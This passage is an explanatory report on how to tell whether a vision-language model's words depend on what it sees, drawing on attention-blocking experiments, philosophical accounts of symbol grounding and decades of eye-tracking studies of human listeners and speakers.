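# What counts as evidence that a multimodal model's words are grounded in what it sees

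## How a vision-language model produces words, and what grounding means

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use these models to caption photographs, read charts and answer questions about medical scans, and they rely on the words to report what the image shows. But the models also learn from very large amounts of text, and much of their output would be a sensible guess even without the image. A word is grounded if the model produced it because of what the relevant part of the image shows, so that different content there would have changed the word. A good guess can produce the same word, which makes it hard to tell whether a word is grounded.

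### From image patches to words

An image encoder, which is a neural network, first cuts the picture into a grid of small square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023 still used in many experiments, takes pictures of 336 by 336 pixels and cuts them into patches of 14 by 14, which gives 24 rows of 24, or 576 patches. The encoder's layers then mix information among the patches, so the vector for a patch in the middle of a banana also contains some information about the rest of the banana and the bowl around it. Another small network converts these vectors into the format that the language part of the model takes as input. The converted vectors are called image tokens.

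Software splits the prompt into text tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks) and looks up a vector for each. The image and text tokens form one sequence, usually with the image tokens first, and the model passes them through a stack of layers, often several dozen.

In each layer, attention moves information between positions in the sequence. The vector at every position yields three more vectors: a query, a key and a value. The attention weight that position i gives to position j comes from comparing the query of i with the key of j:

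weight(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in each query and key vector, and the sum runs over every position that i can attend to, so the weights for each position add up to 1. The model uses these weights to average the value vectors, then transforms the result and adds it to the position's own vector. In the usual design, a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The image tokens come before the prompt, so information can pass from the image tokens to the prompt but not back. A large weight gives a value vector a large share of the average, but it doesn't guarantee that later layers use that information.

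At the end of the stack, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, state this as a conditional probability, which in words (and treating a token as a word) is:

p(word | image, prompt, earlier words)

The system picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs the calculation again for the next one. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each calculated given the tokens before it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, describe the same loop for text-only models and note that the choice of token is partly random, with a temperature setting that controls how readily the system picks a token other than the most likely one. A single output is therefore a noisy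 measurement, and researchers learn more if they can read the probabilities directly.

The encoder finishes processing the whole picture before the model produces its first word. The basic design has no step like a speaker's glance at the bananas just before naming them, although some systems can crop or enlarge part of a picture and encode it again. As the model processes the question, attention also copies image content into the question's positions. The model can then use that content to produce a later word without attending directly to the image tokens at that point.

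Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, tested this indirect route in the open model Qwen2.5-VL-32B by asking it to count objects of a given colour in synthetic scenes. They blocked attention to the image tokens from chosen positions and measured how much accuracy fell. When the model gave only its final answer, blocking attention from the answer positions caused no observed loss, but blocking it from the question positions reduced accuracy if the block began in an early enough layer. Counting questions about real photographs gave the same pattern. When the model reasoned step by step, it needed the image tokens for longer, but in the synthetic scenes the block had less effect once the model had written down the colours it needed. So a model may attend very little to the image while it produces the word "green", and the word may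 still depend entirely on the photograph.

### Green bananas and the language prior

A model's language prior is the probability it gives a word from the text alone. If a model is shown a photograph of green bananas and asked "What colour are the bananas?", its language prior favours "yellow". *Is BERT Blind?* (2023), a study of what language models learn about how things look, uses "banana" as its example of a noun with a strong colour association and "child" as one without. Its test gives the model no picture, only a phrase such as "A picture of a … banana", and the model fills the gap with one of nine colour words.

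Suppose that a model with no image completes "The bananas are" with "yellow" at a probability of 0.70 and "green" at 0.15. Given a photograph of green bananas, it changes these to 0.10 for "yellow" and 0.85 for "green". The photograph has overridden the prior, since the text alone would not have led the model to say "green". If the model still says "yellow", the prior probably outweighed the image. A photograph of ripe bananas would not show whether the image had any influence, because "yellow" would be correct either way.

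A model can correctly call bananas "green" without getting the colour from the bananas. Chen and colleagues open their paper with a caption about a cat on a banana tree with green bananas and leaves, and in such a picture the colour could have come from the leaves. It can also come from earlier words in the caption. Once a caption begins "A bunch of unripe", the text alone makes "green" likely, so the image influenced "green" through the word "unripe". If researchers repaint the bananas yellow but keep the opening words fixed, the model may still write "green". If the model writes the whole caption afresh, both words may disappear. Because the two tests give different answers about whether "green" depended on the image, readers need to know which one the researchers ran to interpret the result.

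Models still struggle to name unusual colours. On the benchmark of unexpected images in *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), most models named object colours correctly only around 30% of the time. The paper attributes these errors to interference from prior knowledge or to faulty binding, where the model attaches a colour to the wrong object, and it doubts that the models fail to register the colours. That is plausible, but accuracy alone cannot show whether the image had too little influence on the word, as with interference, or the wrong part of the image influenced it, as with faulty binding.

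Newer experiments create conflicts between a model's prior and the picture under tighter control. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) recolours bananas, broccoli, carrots and other objects in photographs, and gives some of them their usual colour as a control to separate out errors caused by the recolouring itself. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) colours anywhere from none to all of the object in a line drawing, and records the point at which a model reports that the object "is" that colour. Real bananas are seldom one colour all over, so the right answer can be a matter of degree.

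### Dependence, reference and meaning

The word "grounding" covers at least three questions, and people who disagree about whether models have it are often answering different ones.

Dependence is whether the image caused the model to produce a word, or whether the model would have produced it anyway. Reference is whether the word picks out the right thing in the picture. Computer-vision researchers often use "visual grounding" in this second, narrower sense, for the task of finding the region that a phrase describes. A word can depend on the image and still fail on reference. If green bananas lie beside lemons and the model outputs "yellow bananas" because of the lemons, the colour word came from the image, but from the wrong fruit. A model can also locate the bananas correctly and still take their colour from the prior.

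Philosophers ask whether the model's words have any meaning of their own, apart from the interpretation that readers give them. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked this about the artificial intelligence of the day, which manipulated symbols by rules based only on their shape. He compared such a system to a person trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every entry leads the learner to more entries, without end, and the symbols in them have meaning only for people who already know what they stand for.

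Harnad proposed grounding symbols in sensory input. A system would form image-like copies of that input, learn the features that reliably distinguish horses, for example, from everything they might be confused with, and attach the name "horse" to the detector for those features. It could then form new symbols by combining names it had already grounded. Harnad thought neural networks were natural candidates for learning the features, and a vision-language model somewhat resembles this proposal. But Harnad also held that a sensory copy of a horse does not mean "horse" on its own, just as a camera's image of one does not.

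In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière restate the grounding problem for models that compute with vectors. They distinguish five uses of "grounding" and argue that the central one is the relation between a representation and the thing in the world it represents. Linking words to stored images does not establish that relation, they say, because it connects one representation to another without settling what either is about. In the final version of the paper (2026), they set two conditions for grounding. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, and it must have a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information.

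They argue that even text-only models can meet both. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can talk about it because others passed the information on. A model gets information through a similar chain that ends in its training text. Training that rewards factually accurate answers can then select internal states for the information those states carry. On this view, image input is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. In a blog post on the published paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière add that feeding a model images is not enough by itself. Without a suitable history of learning, its internal states would represent only regularities among pixel values, not the things in the picture.

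Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, reply that the models get round the grounding problem rather than solve it. On their account, people connect words to the world by perceiving, acting and holding one another accountable for what they say. Models work on what people produce in this way, and if their internal states track features of the world, that tracking depends on connections people had already established. Floridi and colleagues extend the argument to images, because a digital photograph is itself a human-made representation. Hattiangadi and Schoubye are sceptical for a different reason. Whether "A bat is stuck in the window" is about an animal or a piece of sports equipment depends on what the speaker intends, and they argue that language models have no intentions of the required kind.

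The point about human-made representations seems weaker for photographs than for text, because light from the bananas determined the pixel values and nobody had to describe the bananas first. Floridi and colleagues answer that a model processes sensor data but lacks the experience that grounds human words. The dispute is then about whether meaning requires experience, intentions, or only the right causal and training history.

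Testing whether the bananas' colour changed the word cannot settle whether the word has meaning. Floridi and colleagues discuss an experiment in which disabling the attention heads that carry image information to the output made the correct word less probable. They accept the result but deny that it shows grounding in their sense. A fruit-sorting machine that prints "green" when its sensor registers green light would do well on tests of dependence and reference, but few people would say it means anything by the word. Conversely, on Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, a model that outputs "yellow" from its prior may have produced a meaningful word that is false. The rest of this report covers dependence and reference and leaves the question of meaning open.

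### Three standards of evidence

Psychologists who record eye movements have long had to ask when a glance at an object shows a link between the object and a word. Their work suggests three standards that also apply to models.

Timing requires the link to the image to occur at a stage of processing where it could have shaped the word. In a model, stages are layers and positions in the sequence, so image content can help explain the word "green" only if it entered the sequence before the model output that word, for example while the model was processing the question.

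Specificity requires a word to be linked more strongly to the thing it refers to than to other things in the scene. In the caption about the cat, the bananas have to matter more for "green" than the leaves do.

Counterfactual dependence requires the word to change accordingly when only the relevant image content changes. Recolouring the bananas yellow should change "green" to "yellow", and recolouring the bowl should not change the word. It is hard to change only the relevant content. Replacing the photograph with a blank one, for example, removes the bananas, the bowl and the leaves along with the bananas' colour, so a changed answer shows only that something in the picture mattered.

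## When people look at what they hear and say

The eye sees fine detail only in the part of a scene that falls on the fovea, a small area of the retina. People therefore inspect a picture by moving their eyes in quick jumps called saccades, with pauses called fixations in between. Researchers can record both with a camera, and if they record speech at the same time, they can work out where a person was looking as each word began and ended. In most of these experiments people listen, and hear a word before looking at what it refers to, but in a smaller number they speak, and look at something before saying the word for it.

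### Listeners

In 1974 the psychologist Roger Cooper played short stories to people sitting in front of a grid of drawings. He told them he was recording their pupil size and that they could look anywhere they wanted. For a story about a photographic safari, the drawings included a lion, a zebra, a snake and a dog. Listeners looked more at the lion, which the story mentioned, than at the snake, which it did not. *Tracking Eye Movements as a Window on Language Processing* (2023), an encyclopedia entry on the method, adds that they looked at the African animals rather than the dog when they heard the word "Africa".

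Listeners' looks followed the speech closely. *Using the visual world paradigm to study language processing* (Huettig, Rommers and Meyer, 2011) reports that more than 90% of the fixations on the critical drawings came during the corresponding word or within 200 milliseconds of its end. That figure describes when the looks happened, not how many of the words drew a look. *Eye tracking and spoken language comprehension* (Kaplan, Levari and Snedeker, 2017) notes that listeners looked at the right drawing even before they had heard the whole word.

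Few psychologists noticed Cooper's paper, and by 1996 it had only eight citations. Interest grew after Tanenhaus, Spivey-Knowlton and colleagues recorded the eye movements of people following spoken instructions to move real objects (*Integration of Visual and Linguistic Information in Spoken Language Comprehension*, 1995). Psychologists now use the name "visual world paradigm" for experiments that record where people look in a scene while they hear speech about it.

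In one of the 1995 tasks, listeners saw four blocks and heard an instruction such as "Touch the starred yellow square." On average, their eyes moved to the target block 250 ms after the end of the word that singled it out. That word was "starred" if only one block had a star, and "square" if two blocks were starred and yellow. So with the same instruction, people looked at the target earlier or later depending on the other blocks.

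Another task used objects whose names begin alike. People heard "Pick up the candy", sometimes with a candle among the objects. On average, they began to move their eyes to the candy 145 ms after the end of the word when there was no candle, and 230 ms after it when there was one.

These numbers include the time a person needs to launch an eye movement, which Tanenhaus and colleagues put at about 200 ms. If that is right, a look that starts 145 ms after the word ends reflects a choice made about 55 ms before it ended. The exact lead is uncertain, because *Tracking the Time Course of Spoken Word Recognition Using Eye Movements* (Allopenna, Magnuson and Tanenhaus, 1998) gives a minimum of 150 ms for simpler tasks, which would put the choice only 5 ms before the end. The 85 ms delay that the candle added is more certain, because the launch time applies equally with and without a candle.

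Tanenhaus and colleagues also kept the words the same and changed the scene. "Put the apple on the towel in the box" is briefly ambiguous, because "on the towel" could describe where the apple is or where it should go. One scene had an apple on a towel, an empty towel, a box and a pencil. Listeners looked at the empty towel on 55% of trials, which suggests they took it for the destination. They never looked at it when they heard "the apple that's on the towel" instead.

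In the other scene, a second apple, on a napkin, replaced the pencil. Listeners now needed "on the towel" to tell the apples apart, and they no longer looked at the empty towel more often when the wording was ambiguous. In response to "the apple", they had looked at the pencil on at most 6% of trials, but they looked at the wrong apple on 61% of trials with the ambiguous wording and 42% with the unambiguous wording. Only six people took part, with three trials each per condition, so each percentage is based on at most 18 trials.

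### Counting looks

At any moment a listener is looking at one thing, so a single trial cannot show how strongly the listener is considering each object. Researchers get a graded measure by averaging over many trials. They line the trials up at the start of the critical word, divide the time after it into short steps, and calculate for each step:

proportion(object, t) = number of trials with the gaze on the object at time t / number of trials

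Suppose a display shows a beaker, a beetle, a loudspeaker and a carriage around a central cross, and people hear "Pick up the beaker" on 100 trials. At 300 ms into "beaker", they are looking at the beaker in 22 trials, the beetle in 20, the loudspeaker in 6, the carriage in 6 and still at the cross in 46. The proportions for the beaker and the beetle are 0.22 and 0.20. Plotted over time, these proportions form smooth curves, even though the gaze jumps abruptly on each trial, because the jumps happen at slightly different moments across trials.

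Allopenna and colleagues plotted such curves for 12 people looking at displays like this one. "Beetle" starts with the same sounds as "beaker", "speaker" rhymes with "beaker", and "carriage" sounds very little like it. Listeners looked at the cross until they heard the instruction, then used a mouse to click on the object and move it. Every 33 ms, a video recorder stored where they were looking.

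From about 200 ms after the word began, people looked more at both the beaker and the beetle than at the carriage. The two diverged at about 400 ms, when looks to the beaker kept rising and looks to the beetle fell. The loudspeaker began to draw extra looks shortly after 300 ms, but its peak was lower than the beetle's. The words lasted 375 ms on average, so many looks to the beetle came when the word was nearly or completely over. Because an eye movement takes time to launch, these looks were responses to an earlier part of the word, when what the listener had heard could still have become "beetle", rather than mistakes.

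The proportion of looks to expect by chance is hard to determine. Someone looking at random among four pictures would look at each a quarter of the time, but early in the word people are often still looking at the cross, which lowers the figure for every picture. In the invented example, the beetle gets 20% of looks, which is less than a quarter but more than three times the carriage's share. Allopenna and colleagues therefore compared each similar-sounding object with the unrelated one. Averaged over the trial, the beetle and its counterparts in other displays drew reliably more looks than the unrelated object, and so did the rhyming objects. The evidence for rhymes was weaker, because their effect fell just short of significance when all four kinds of object were present and the analysis covered only the first look of each trial.

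An unrelated object is a fair comparison only if people are as likely to look at it as at the others before anyone speaks. Allopenna and colleagues showed every object equally often and made each one the target equally often, so that listeners could not learn which to expect. The experimenter who read the instructions aloud could not see the display. Huettig and colleagues warn that if people already favour one object before the critical word, the analysis has to correct for it. They add that one long fixation can span several neighbouring time steps, so those steps are not the independent observations that some common statistical tests assume.

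Allopenna and colleagues tested whether people looked at the loudspeaker only because, with four pictures to choose from, they checked anything that sounded roughly right. They played six new listeners longer and longer fragments of each word, always from its beginning, and asked them to guess the object after each one. Repeating the beginning should favour "beetle" over "speaker". These listeners often looked at the beetle, but they looked at the loudspeaker no more than at the carriage. A small display is therefore not enough to make people look at rhyming objects, although Allopenna and colleagues accept that it may have contributed a little.

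Curves like these describe where people looked. To draw conclusions about word recognition from them, researchers need a linking hypothesis, an explicit assumption about how the measured signal relates to the process they care about. Allopenna and colleagues assumed that the chance of looking at an object depends on how likely it is, given the speech so far, to be the target. They took the strength of each candidate word from TRACE, a computer model of spoken word recognition, and converted it into a predicted proportion of looks:

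p(look at i) = D · exp(k · aᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(k · aⱼ)

Here aᵢ is the activation of object i's name in TRACE, the sum runs over the four objects on the screen, and k sets how strongly the formula weights the most active name. D is the highest current activation among the four, divided by the highest in the whole simulation. D keeps the predictions low at the start of the word, when the listener has heard too little to look anywhere. The fraction has the same form as the formula for attention weights in a vision-language model.

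The predictions closely matched the recorded looks, with an r² of 0.99 (1 would be a perfect linear fit). This was partly due to tuning, since Allopenna and colleagues let k increase over time and chose the delay before the first predicted look to get the best fit. With a constant k, r² fell from 0.90 to 0.68 for objects like the beetle and from 0.87 to 0.57 for the rhyming ones. But the assumption was explicit enough for other researchers to test, and it was modest, because it did not require people to always attend to what they are looking at.

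### Looking at the cake before "cake"

In the experiments so far, people looked at an object because they heard it described. In *Incremental interpretation at verbs*, Altmann and Kamide (1999) tested whether a verb could make people look at an object before the sentence mentioned it. One of their 16 scenes showed a boy sitting on the floor with a cake, a toy train, a toy car and a balloon. People heard either "The boy will eat the cake" or "The boy will move the cake". The cake was the only object the boy could eat, but he could move any of them.

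Altmann and Kamide ran the experiment twice, with 24 people each time. The first group had to judge whether each sentence could apply to its picture. The second group had no task and were told that it didn't matter whether the sentences matched the pictures. The table gives averages over all the scenes, with the cake standing for the target object in each.

| | After "eat" | After "move" |
|---|---|---|
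| With the judging task: first look at the cake began before the word "cake" | 54% of trials | 38% of trials |
| With the judging task: average start of the first look | 85 ms before "cake" began | 127 ms after "cake" began |
| With no task: first look at the cake began before the word "cake" | 32% of trials | 18% of trials |
| With no task: average start of the first look | 291 ms after "cake" began | 536 ms after "cake" began |

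In both groups, people looked at the cake earlier after "eat" than after "move". The picture and the noun were the same, so the verb is the likely cause. Altmann and Kamide checked that the verbs did not differ reliably in length, and they ignored looks that started before the verb. The verb did not reliably change how often either group looked first at one of the other objects, so "eat" did not simply make people look around sooner.

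On average, people looked at the cake before they heard "cake" only in the group with the judging task, though psychologists often summarise the whole result that way. In the other group, the first look after "eat" began before the noun on about a third of trials, and on average it came well after the noun had started. The judging task apparently made people anticipate the noun. The difference of roughly 200 ms between the verbs is better evidence because it appeared in both groups.

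Even after "move", the first group looked at the cake early on 38% of trials. Altmann and Kamide suggest that the targets may have been more eye-catching than the other objects, or more plausible things to move. When 50 other people saw the scenes and completed sentences such as "The boy will move the", they named the target twice as often as any other single object. An early look at the cake is therefore weak evidence that the listener has understood "eat", and the evidence comes instead from the increase in early looks when "eat" replaces "move".

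### Speakers

A model that captions a photograph is in the position of a speaker rather than a listener, since the picture comes before the words. In *Viewing and naming objects*, Meyer, Sleiderink and Levelt (1998) recorded the eye movements of 36 Dutch speakers as they named pairs of drawings from left to right, for example "scooter and hat". On average, a speaker's gaze landed on the left-hand object 71 ms after the picture appeared and left it at 509 ms, and the speaker began to talk 262 ms later. So people started looking at the scooter about 700 ms before they said its name, and were usually looking at the hat by the time they spoke.

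Meyer and colleagues tested whether speakers look away from an object as soon as they recognise it. They chose some objects with common names, such as "door" and "chair", and others with rare names, such as "rake" and "sledge". An earlier test had shown that people recognise the two sets equally fast. Speakers nevertheless looked on average 34 ms longer at objects with rare names, and took 38 ms longer to start talking.

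A second experiment used the same drawings, mixed with drawings of made-up shapes. The 28 participants only had to decide whether each drawing showed a real object, which they could do without finding its name. They looked at objects with common names for 385 ms and at those with rare names for 382 ms. The extra time in the first experiment therefore probably came from retrieving the name. Speakers seem to keep looking at an object until they have the sound of its name ready, so the time they spend looking includes preparing the word as well as recognizing the picture.

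On 47% of trials the speaker looked back at the left-hand object, usually well after starting to speak (937 ms on average). Meyer and colleagues suggest that the speakers may have been checking what they had said. These looks went to the correct object and were clearly connected with the word, but they came too late to help produce it. The total time each speaker spent looking at the scooter during the trial would include both these late looks and the earlier ones that could have helped.

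Speakers in this experiment almost always looked first at the left-hand object, but they had to name it first, so the order of their looks could simply reflect the instruction. In *What the eyes say about speaking*, Griffin and Bock (2000) instead asked people to describe pictures of simple events in their own words. Speakers began to look at each element less than a second before naming it. The order of their looks predicted the order in which they mentioned things, even when the researchers changed which way the picture faced or who was doing what to whom. Their first eye movements resembled those of people who only had to understand the event. Griffin and Bock concluded that speakers quickly grasp what is happening and use that understanding to choose the subject of the sentence, rather than starting with whatever stands out most.

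### Photographs

Most of these displays contained a few drawings, and the sentences were short. In *Look Hear*, Mondal, Ahn and colleagues collected a much larger set of recordings using 2,094 photographs of everyday scenes. Each photograph came with a phrase that picks out one object, such as "elephant on right in water" or "taxi on the right partly cut off". The phrases came from a game in which one player had to describe an object well enough for another to find it. A photograph may contain several elephants, so the listener often needs the later words to find the right one.

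In each trial, the photograph appeared 200 ms before the phrase began, which was too short for an eye movement. The listener had to look at the described object as quickly as possible and press a button when they found it. Software aligned the audio with the text, so the researchers could match each fixation to the word the listener was hearing. The 220 participants produced 19,738 eye-movement recordings, about nine for each photograph.

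Mondal and colleagues describe people who wait for more words, scan several candidates, or check an object after they seem to have found it. Looking at the wrong elephant during "elephant" can be sensible when the words so far fit more than one elephant, much like looking at the wrong apple. But the smaller experiments are better evidence that the words caused the looks. Mondal and colleagues collected their recordings to train a program that predicts gaze, and they paired each photograph with only one phrase. A viewer might look at a large elephant in the middle of a photograph whatever the phrase was. The listeners were also told to look at the target, so the recordings cannot show how often people do so unprompted, as Cooper's listeners did.

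### Infants

A 14-month-old can say few words and cannot follow complicated instructions, but will look at pictures. In the looking-while-listening method, the child sees two pictures side by side and hears a sentence that names one of them, such as "Look at the bulldozer." If the child looks more at the bulldozer than at the other picture (the distractor), the child probably knows something about the word.

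A child who is shown two pictures and doesn't know the word would look at each about half the time, unless one was more attractive. Researchers can correct for such preferences by measuring where the child looks before hearing the word. If a child looks at the bulldozer 60% of the time before hearing "bulldozer" and 70% after, the word has added 10 percentage points. Comparing 70% with 50% would give 20 points and count the child's liking for bulldozers as knowledge of the word.

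*Examining the precision of infants' visual concepts by leveraging vision-language models* (Sepuri, Zettersten and Long, 2025) used this method with 91 children aged 14 to 24 months. Caregivers ran the sessions online, and software classified the child's gaze in the video as left, right or away. For each trial, Sepuri and colleagues measured the share of looking time spent on the named picture from 300 to 3,500 ms after the name began, then subtracted the share from the two seconds before the name began. The 300 ms delay gives the child time to hear the start of the word and start an eye movement.

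Each of eight target words was tested with two distractor pictures, one similar to the target picture and one not. The bulldozer, for example, appeared next to a tractor in some trials and an orange in others. In other trials, the distractors were the named pictures. The researchers measured the similarity of two pictures using CLIP, a neural network trained on images and their captions, which converts each picture into a vector. The more closely the two vectors point in the same direction, the more similar the pictures are by this measure.

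Children looked less at the named picture as the distractor became more similar to it (slope −0.06, standard error 0.02). Differences in how eye-catching the two pictures were, as estimated by another program, did not predict where the children looked. Sepuri and colleagues conclude that children of this age have partial knowledge of what many words refer to. A child who looks at a bulldozer rather than an orange may know only that a bulldozer is some kind of vehicle, which is not enough to choose it over a tractor. A test with an easy distractor can therefore make a vague link between word and picture look precise.

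The study gives less support to the claim that similarity is the only cause. Children also looked less at the named picture when the word was usually learned later, and the researchers could not separate the effect of similarity from that of word difficulty in this sample. Eight target words are also few for a general claim about early vocabulary.

### Why the evidence persuaded psychologists

In older methods, people judged a sentence or answered a question about it afterwards. As Kaplan and colleagues point out, such answers reveal only the listener's final interpretation. Someone who picks up the beaker will give the same final answer whether or not they briefly considered the beetle. Eye trackers made the intermediate steps visible without interrupting the speech. Altmann and Kamide's tracker took a reading every 4 ms, an interval far shorter than the differences of about 200 ms they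 found between "eat" and "move".

Good time resolution would have been of little use without suitable comparisons, because people look at pictures for many reasons and may look at the right object at the right moment by coincidence. The beetle, the second apple and the tractor were alternatives to the target, each wrong in a known way. When people divided their looks between the target and one of these competitors, then settled on the target once the speech ruled the competitor out, a preference for one of the pictures could not easily explain where they looked.

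Several of the early samples were very small, so the results needed replicating. Spivey (2002) published the full details of the apple experiment along with a second experiment. Allopenna and colleagues mention that other researchers had repeated experiments of this kind with digitised speech instead of an experimenter reading from a script. The finding about "eat" and "move" also extended to new cases. Huettig and colleagues report that listeners looked more at a motorbike when they heard "The man will ride" and more at a carousel when they heard "The girl will ride", so the listeners were combining the verb with its subject.

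Huettig and colleagues also describe a 1999 study in which Trueswell and colleagues repeated the apple experiment with adults and five-year-olds. The adults again looked less at the empty towel when there were two apples. The children looked at it equally often in both scenes, so their eyes followed the words, but they did not use the picture the way the adults did.

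## When human gaze and reference come apart

In the experiments so far, people mostly looked at the thing a word referred to, or at something the unfinished phrase could still have meant. But gaze is a fallible sign of reference even in people, because they also look at things a word could not refer to and sometimes look straight at an object without noticing it.

### Related objects and empty places

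In 1974, some of Cooper's listeners looked at a sailboat when they heard "lake", and 53% of those looks began during the word. When listeners looked at a dog on hearing "dog", 57% of the looks began during the word, so the timing was almost the same. *Word meaning and the control of eye fixation* (Huettig and Altmann, 2005) followed up this neglected result with better controls.

Huettig and Altmann showed 60 English speakers four line drawings while playing a sentence that mentioned, for example, a piano. The participants' only task was to listen carefully. Depending on the version, the drawings included a piano, a trumpet or both, along with unrelated objects. The table shows how likely participants were to start an eye movement towards each object during the word, averaged over 30 pairs of objects like this one. Huettig and Altmann shifted the time window 200 ms later because eye movements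 take time to launch.

| Drawings on the screen | Towards the piano | Towards the trumpet | Towards an unrelated object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piano, no trumpet | 0.39 | – | 0.14 |
| Trumpet, no piano | – | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Both | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

When the piano was missing, listeners looked at the trumpet about as often as they had looked at the piano. A researcher who saw only those recordings might conclude that the listeners had heard "trumpet". They showed a preference for the piano only when both instruments were on the screen, and even then they looked at the trumpet more than at the unrelated objects.

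Huettig and Altmann left out any pair of objects if even one person in a published set of word associations had given one name in response to the other, so the looks are unlikely to come from a habit of linking the two words. Across the 24 pairs with suitable data, people looked more at the related object when its meaning was closer to the word's (r = 0.44), while similarity of shape made no reliable difference. With so few pairs, the correlation is imprecise (95% interval roughly 0.05 to 0.7). But Huettig and Altmann (2011) report that other measures of relatedness also predicted looks, including one calculated from the contexts in which words appear in text, so the statistics of text partly predict where people look in a picture.

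In a 2004 experiment, Altmann showed people a picture of a man, a woman, a cake and a newspaper, then a blank screen, and then played the sentence "The man will eat the cake". During "eat" they tended to look at the place where the cake had been, although the screen had been blank for more than two seconds. Their gaze reflected their memory of the scene, since looking at a blank screen could not have told them anything new about the cake.

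Looking at the place where an object used to be may still help people remember it. In *Looking at nothing facilitates memory retrieval*, people heard a word and looked at the object's empty location before answering from memory. In a second experiment, people answered less accurately when they had to keep their eyes on the centre of the screen. However, keeping the eyes still is an extra task, which could also have lowered accuracy.

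### The right object and the wrong word

Griffin and Oppenheimer (2006) asked speakers to give objects deliberately wrong names and found that they looked at each object while preparing its wrong name, just as speakers do when preparing a correct one. The speakers looked at the object they were talking about, even though the word they were preparing did not describe it.

Speakers also look at the object when they misname it by accident. In *The Eyes Are Right When the Mouth Is Wrong*, Griffin (2004) collected slips that speakers had corrected themselves, such as starting to say "hammer" for an axe. The looks before wrong names closely resembled those before right ones. Rushing, seeing too little of the object or failing to check the name against it should have made the looks before a slip shorter. According to a news release from Georgia Tech, where Griffin worked, the sample was 41 errors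 by 33 speakers, and Griffin said that people looked slightly longer before an error. Speakers did look at the object for more time after starting a wrong name, but that was too late to affect their choice of word.

A long look at the axe is therefore good evidence that the speaker is talking about it, but not that the next word will be "axe". The same problem arises when a vision-language model calls green bananas "yellow", because evidence that the model used the right part of the picture would fit either colour word.

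### Looking without noticing, and noticing without looking

Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small growths that can be a sign of cancer. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty of the radiologists did not see it, and eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked directly at its location.

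Psychologists call this inattentional blindness: people miss something obvious because they are attending to something else. A gorilla has no bearing on a search for nodules, so missing it need not be a fault. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, hid a gorilla in fingerprints and found that professional analysts were more likely than novices to miss a large one. They interpret this as a sign of expertise, because the analysts had learned to filter out irrelevant information. But in some studies covered by the review *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, the unexpected object mattered clinically, such as a large breast mass.

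The recordings show that a person can look at an object without being able to say what it is. The radiologists who didn't report the gorilla may still have registered it briefly and forgotten it, or processed it without becoming aware of it.

People can also attend to something without looking at it, which psychologists call covert attention. In the standard experiment, which Michael Posner made well known around 1980, people keep their eyes on the centre of a screen while a cue indicates where a target will probably appear. They respond faster when the target appears there than elsewhere. An eye tracker would record the same steady gaze wherever the person's attention was.

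The fact that a person didn't look at an object is therefore weak evidence that they didn't use it. The counting experiment by Osaka and colleagues showed that the same caution applies to attention in models.

### Moving the first look

Speakers look at things shortly before naming them, but this does not show that the look influenced the words. They may already have decided what to say, and looked at each thing because its name was next. In *Reversing the Hands of Time Changing the Mapping From Seeing to Saying*, Kuchinsky, Bock and Irwin (2011) asked people to tell the time from clock faces, and told some of them to treat the big hand as the hour hand and the little hand as the minute hand. People's looks followed what they were about to say rather than what the hands looked like, which is evidence that a plan for what to say can guide the eyes. Telling the time has a nearly fixed wording,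 though, so the plan may guide the eyes more in this task than when people describe a scene freely.

To test whether where people look also influences what they say, researchers have to direct people's gaze. *Describing Events* (Esaulova, Penke and Dolscheid, 2019) summarises an early attempt, Russell Tomlin's "fish film" of 1995. Speakers watched one fish swallow another while an arrow pointed at one of the fish. When the arrow pointed at the fish that got eaten, speakers more often used the passive voice, as in "The blue fish is being eaten by the red fish". But speakers could see the arrow and may have taken it as a hint about which fish to talk about.

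Gleitman, January and colleagues (2007), in *On the give and take between event apprehension and utterance formulation*, used a cue to briefly draw speakers' gaze to the place where one of the characters in a picture was about to appear. Each picture had at least two natural descriptions, such as "The man chases the dog" and "The dog flees from the man", or "A cat and a dog" and "A dog and a cat". The cue made speakers more likely to choose the cued character as the subject or to name it first, and they adjusted the verb or the word order to fit. They reported being unaware that anything had directed their attention.

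A second experiment extended the result to the choice between active and passive sentences, such as "The girl is kicking the boy" and "The boy is being kicked by the girl", and to verbs like "meet", where either person can be the subject. Speakers' early shifts of attention influenced word order even when no cue had prompted those shifts.

Speakers saw the same picture whichever character the cue favoured, so differences between pictures cannot explain the change in wording. If the speakers' reports are accurate, they probably weren't responding deliberately to a hint either. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between looks and words, because the researchers controlled where speakers looked first.

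The experiment does not show that the eye movement itself mattered. The cue also attracted covert attention, which could have influenced the sentence without an eye movement, or the cue could have made the character easier to recognise and name. In *Attention and memory play different roles in syntactic choice during sentence production*, Myachykov, Garrod and Scheepers tried to separate these effects with 24 English speakers and drawings of events such as a cowboy punching a boxer. The cue was either a red dot, which showed only where a character would be, or a preview of the character, which also showed who it would be. The cue lasted 70 or 700 ms, and speakers had to look at it.

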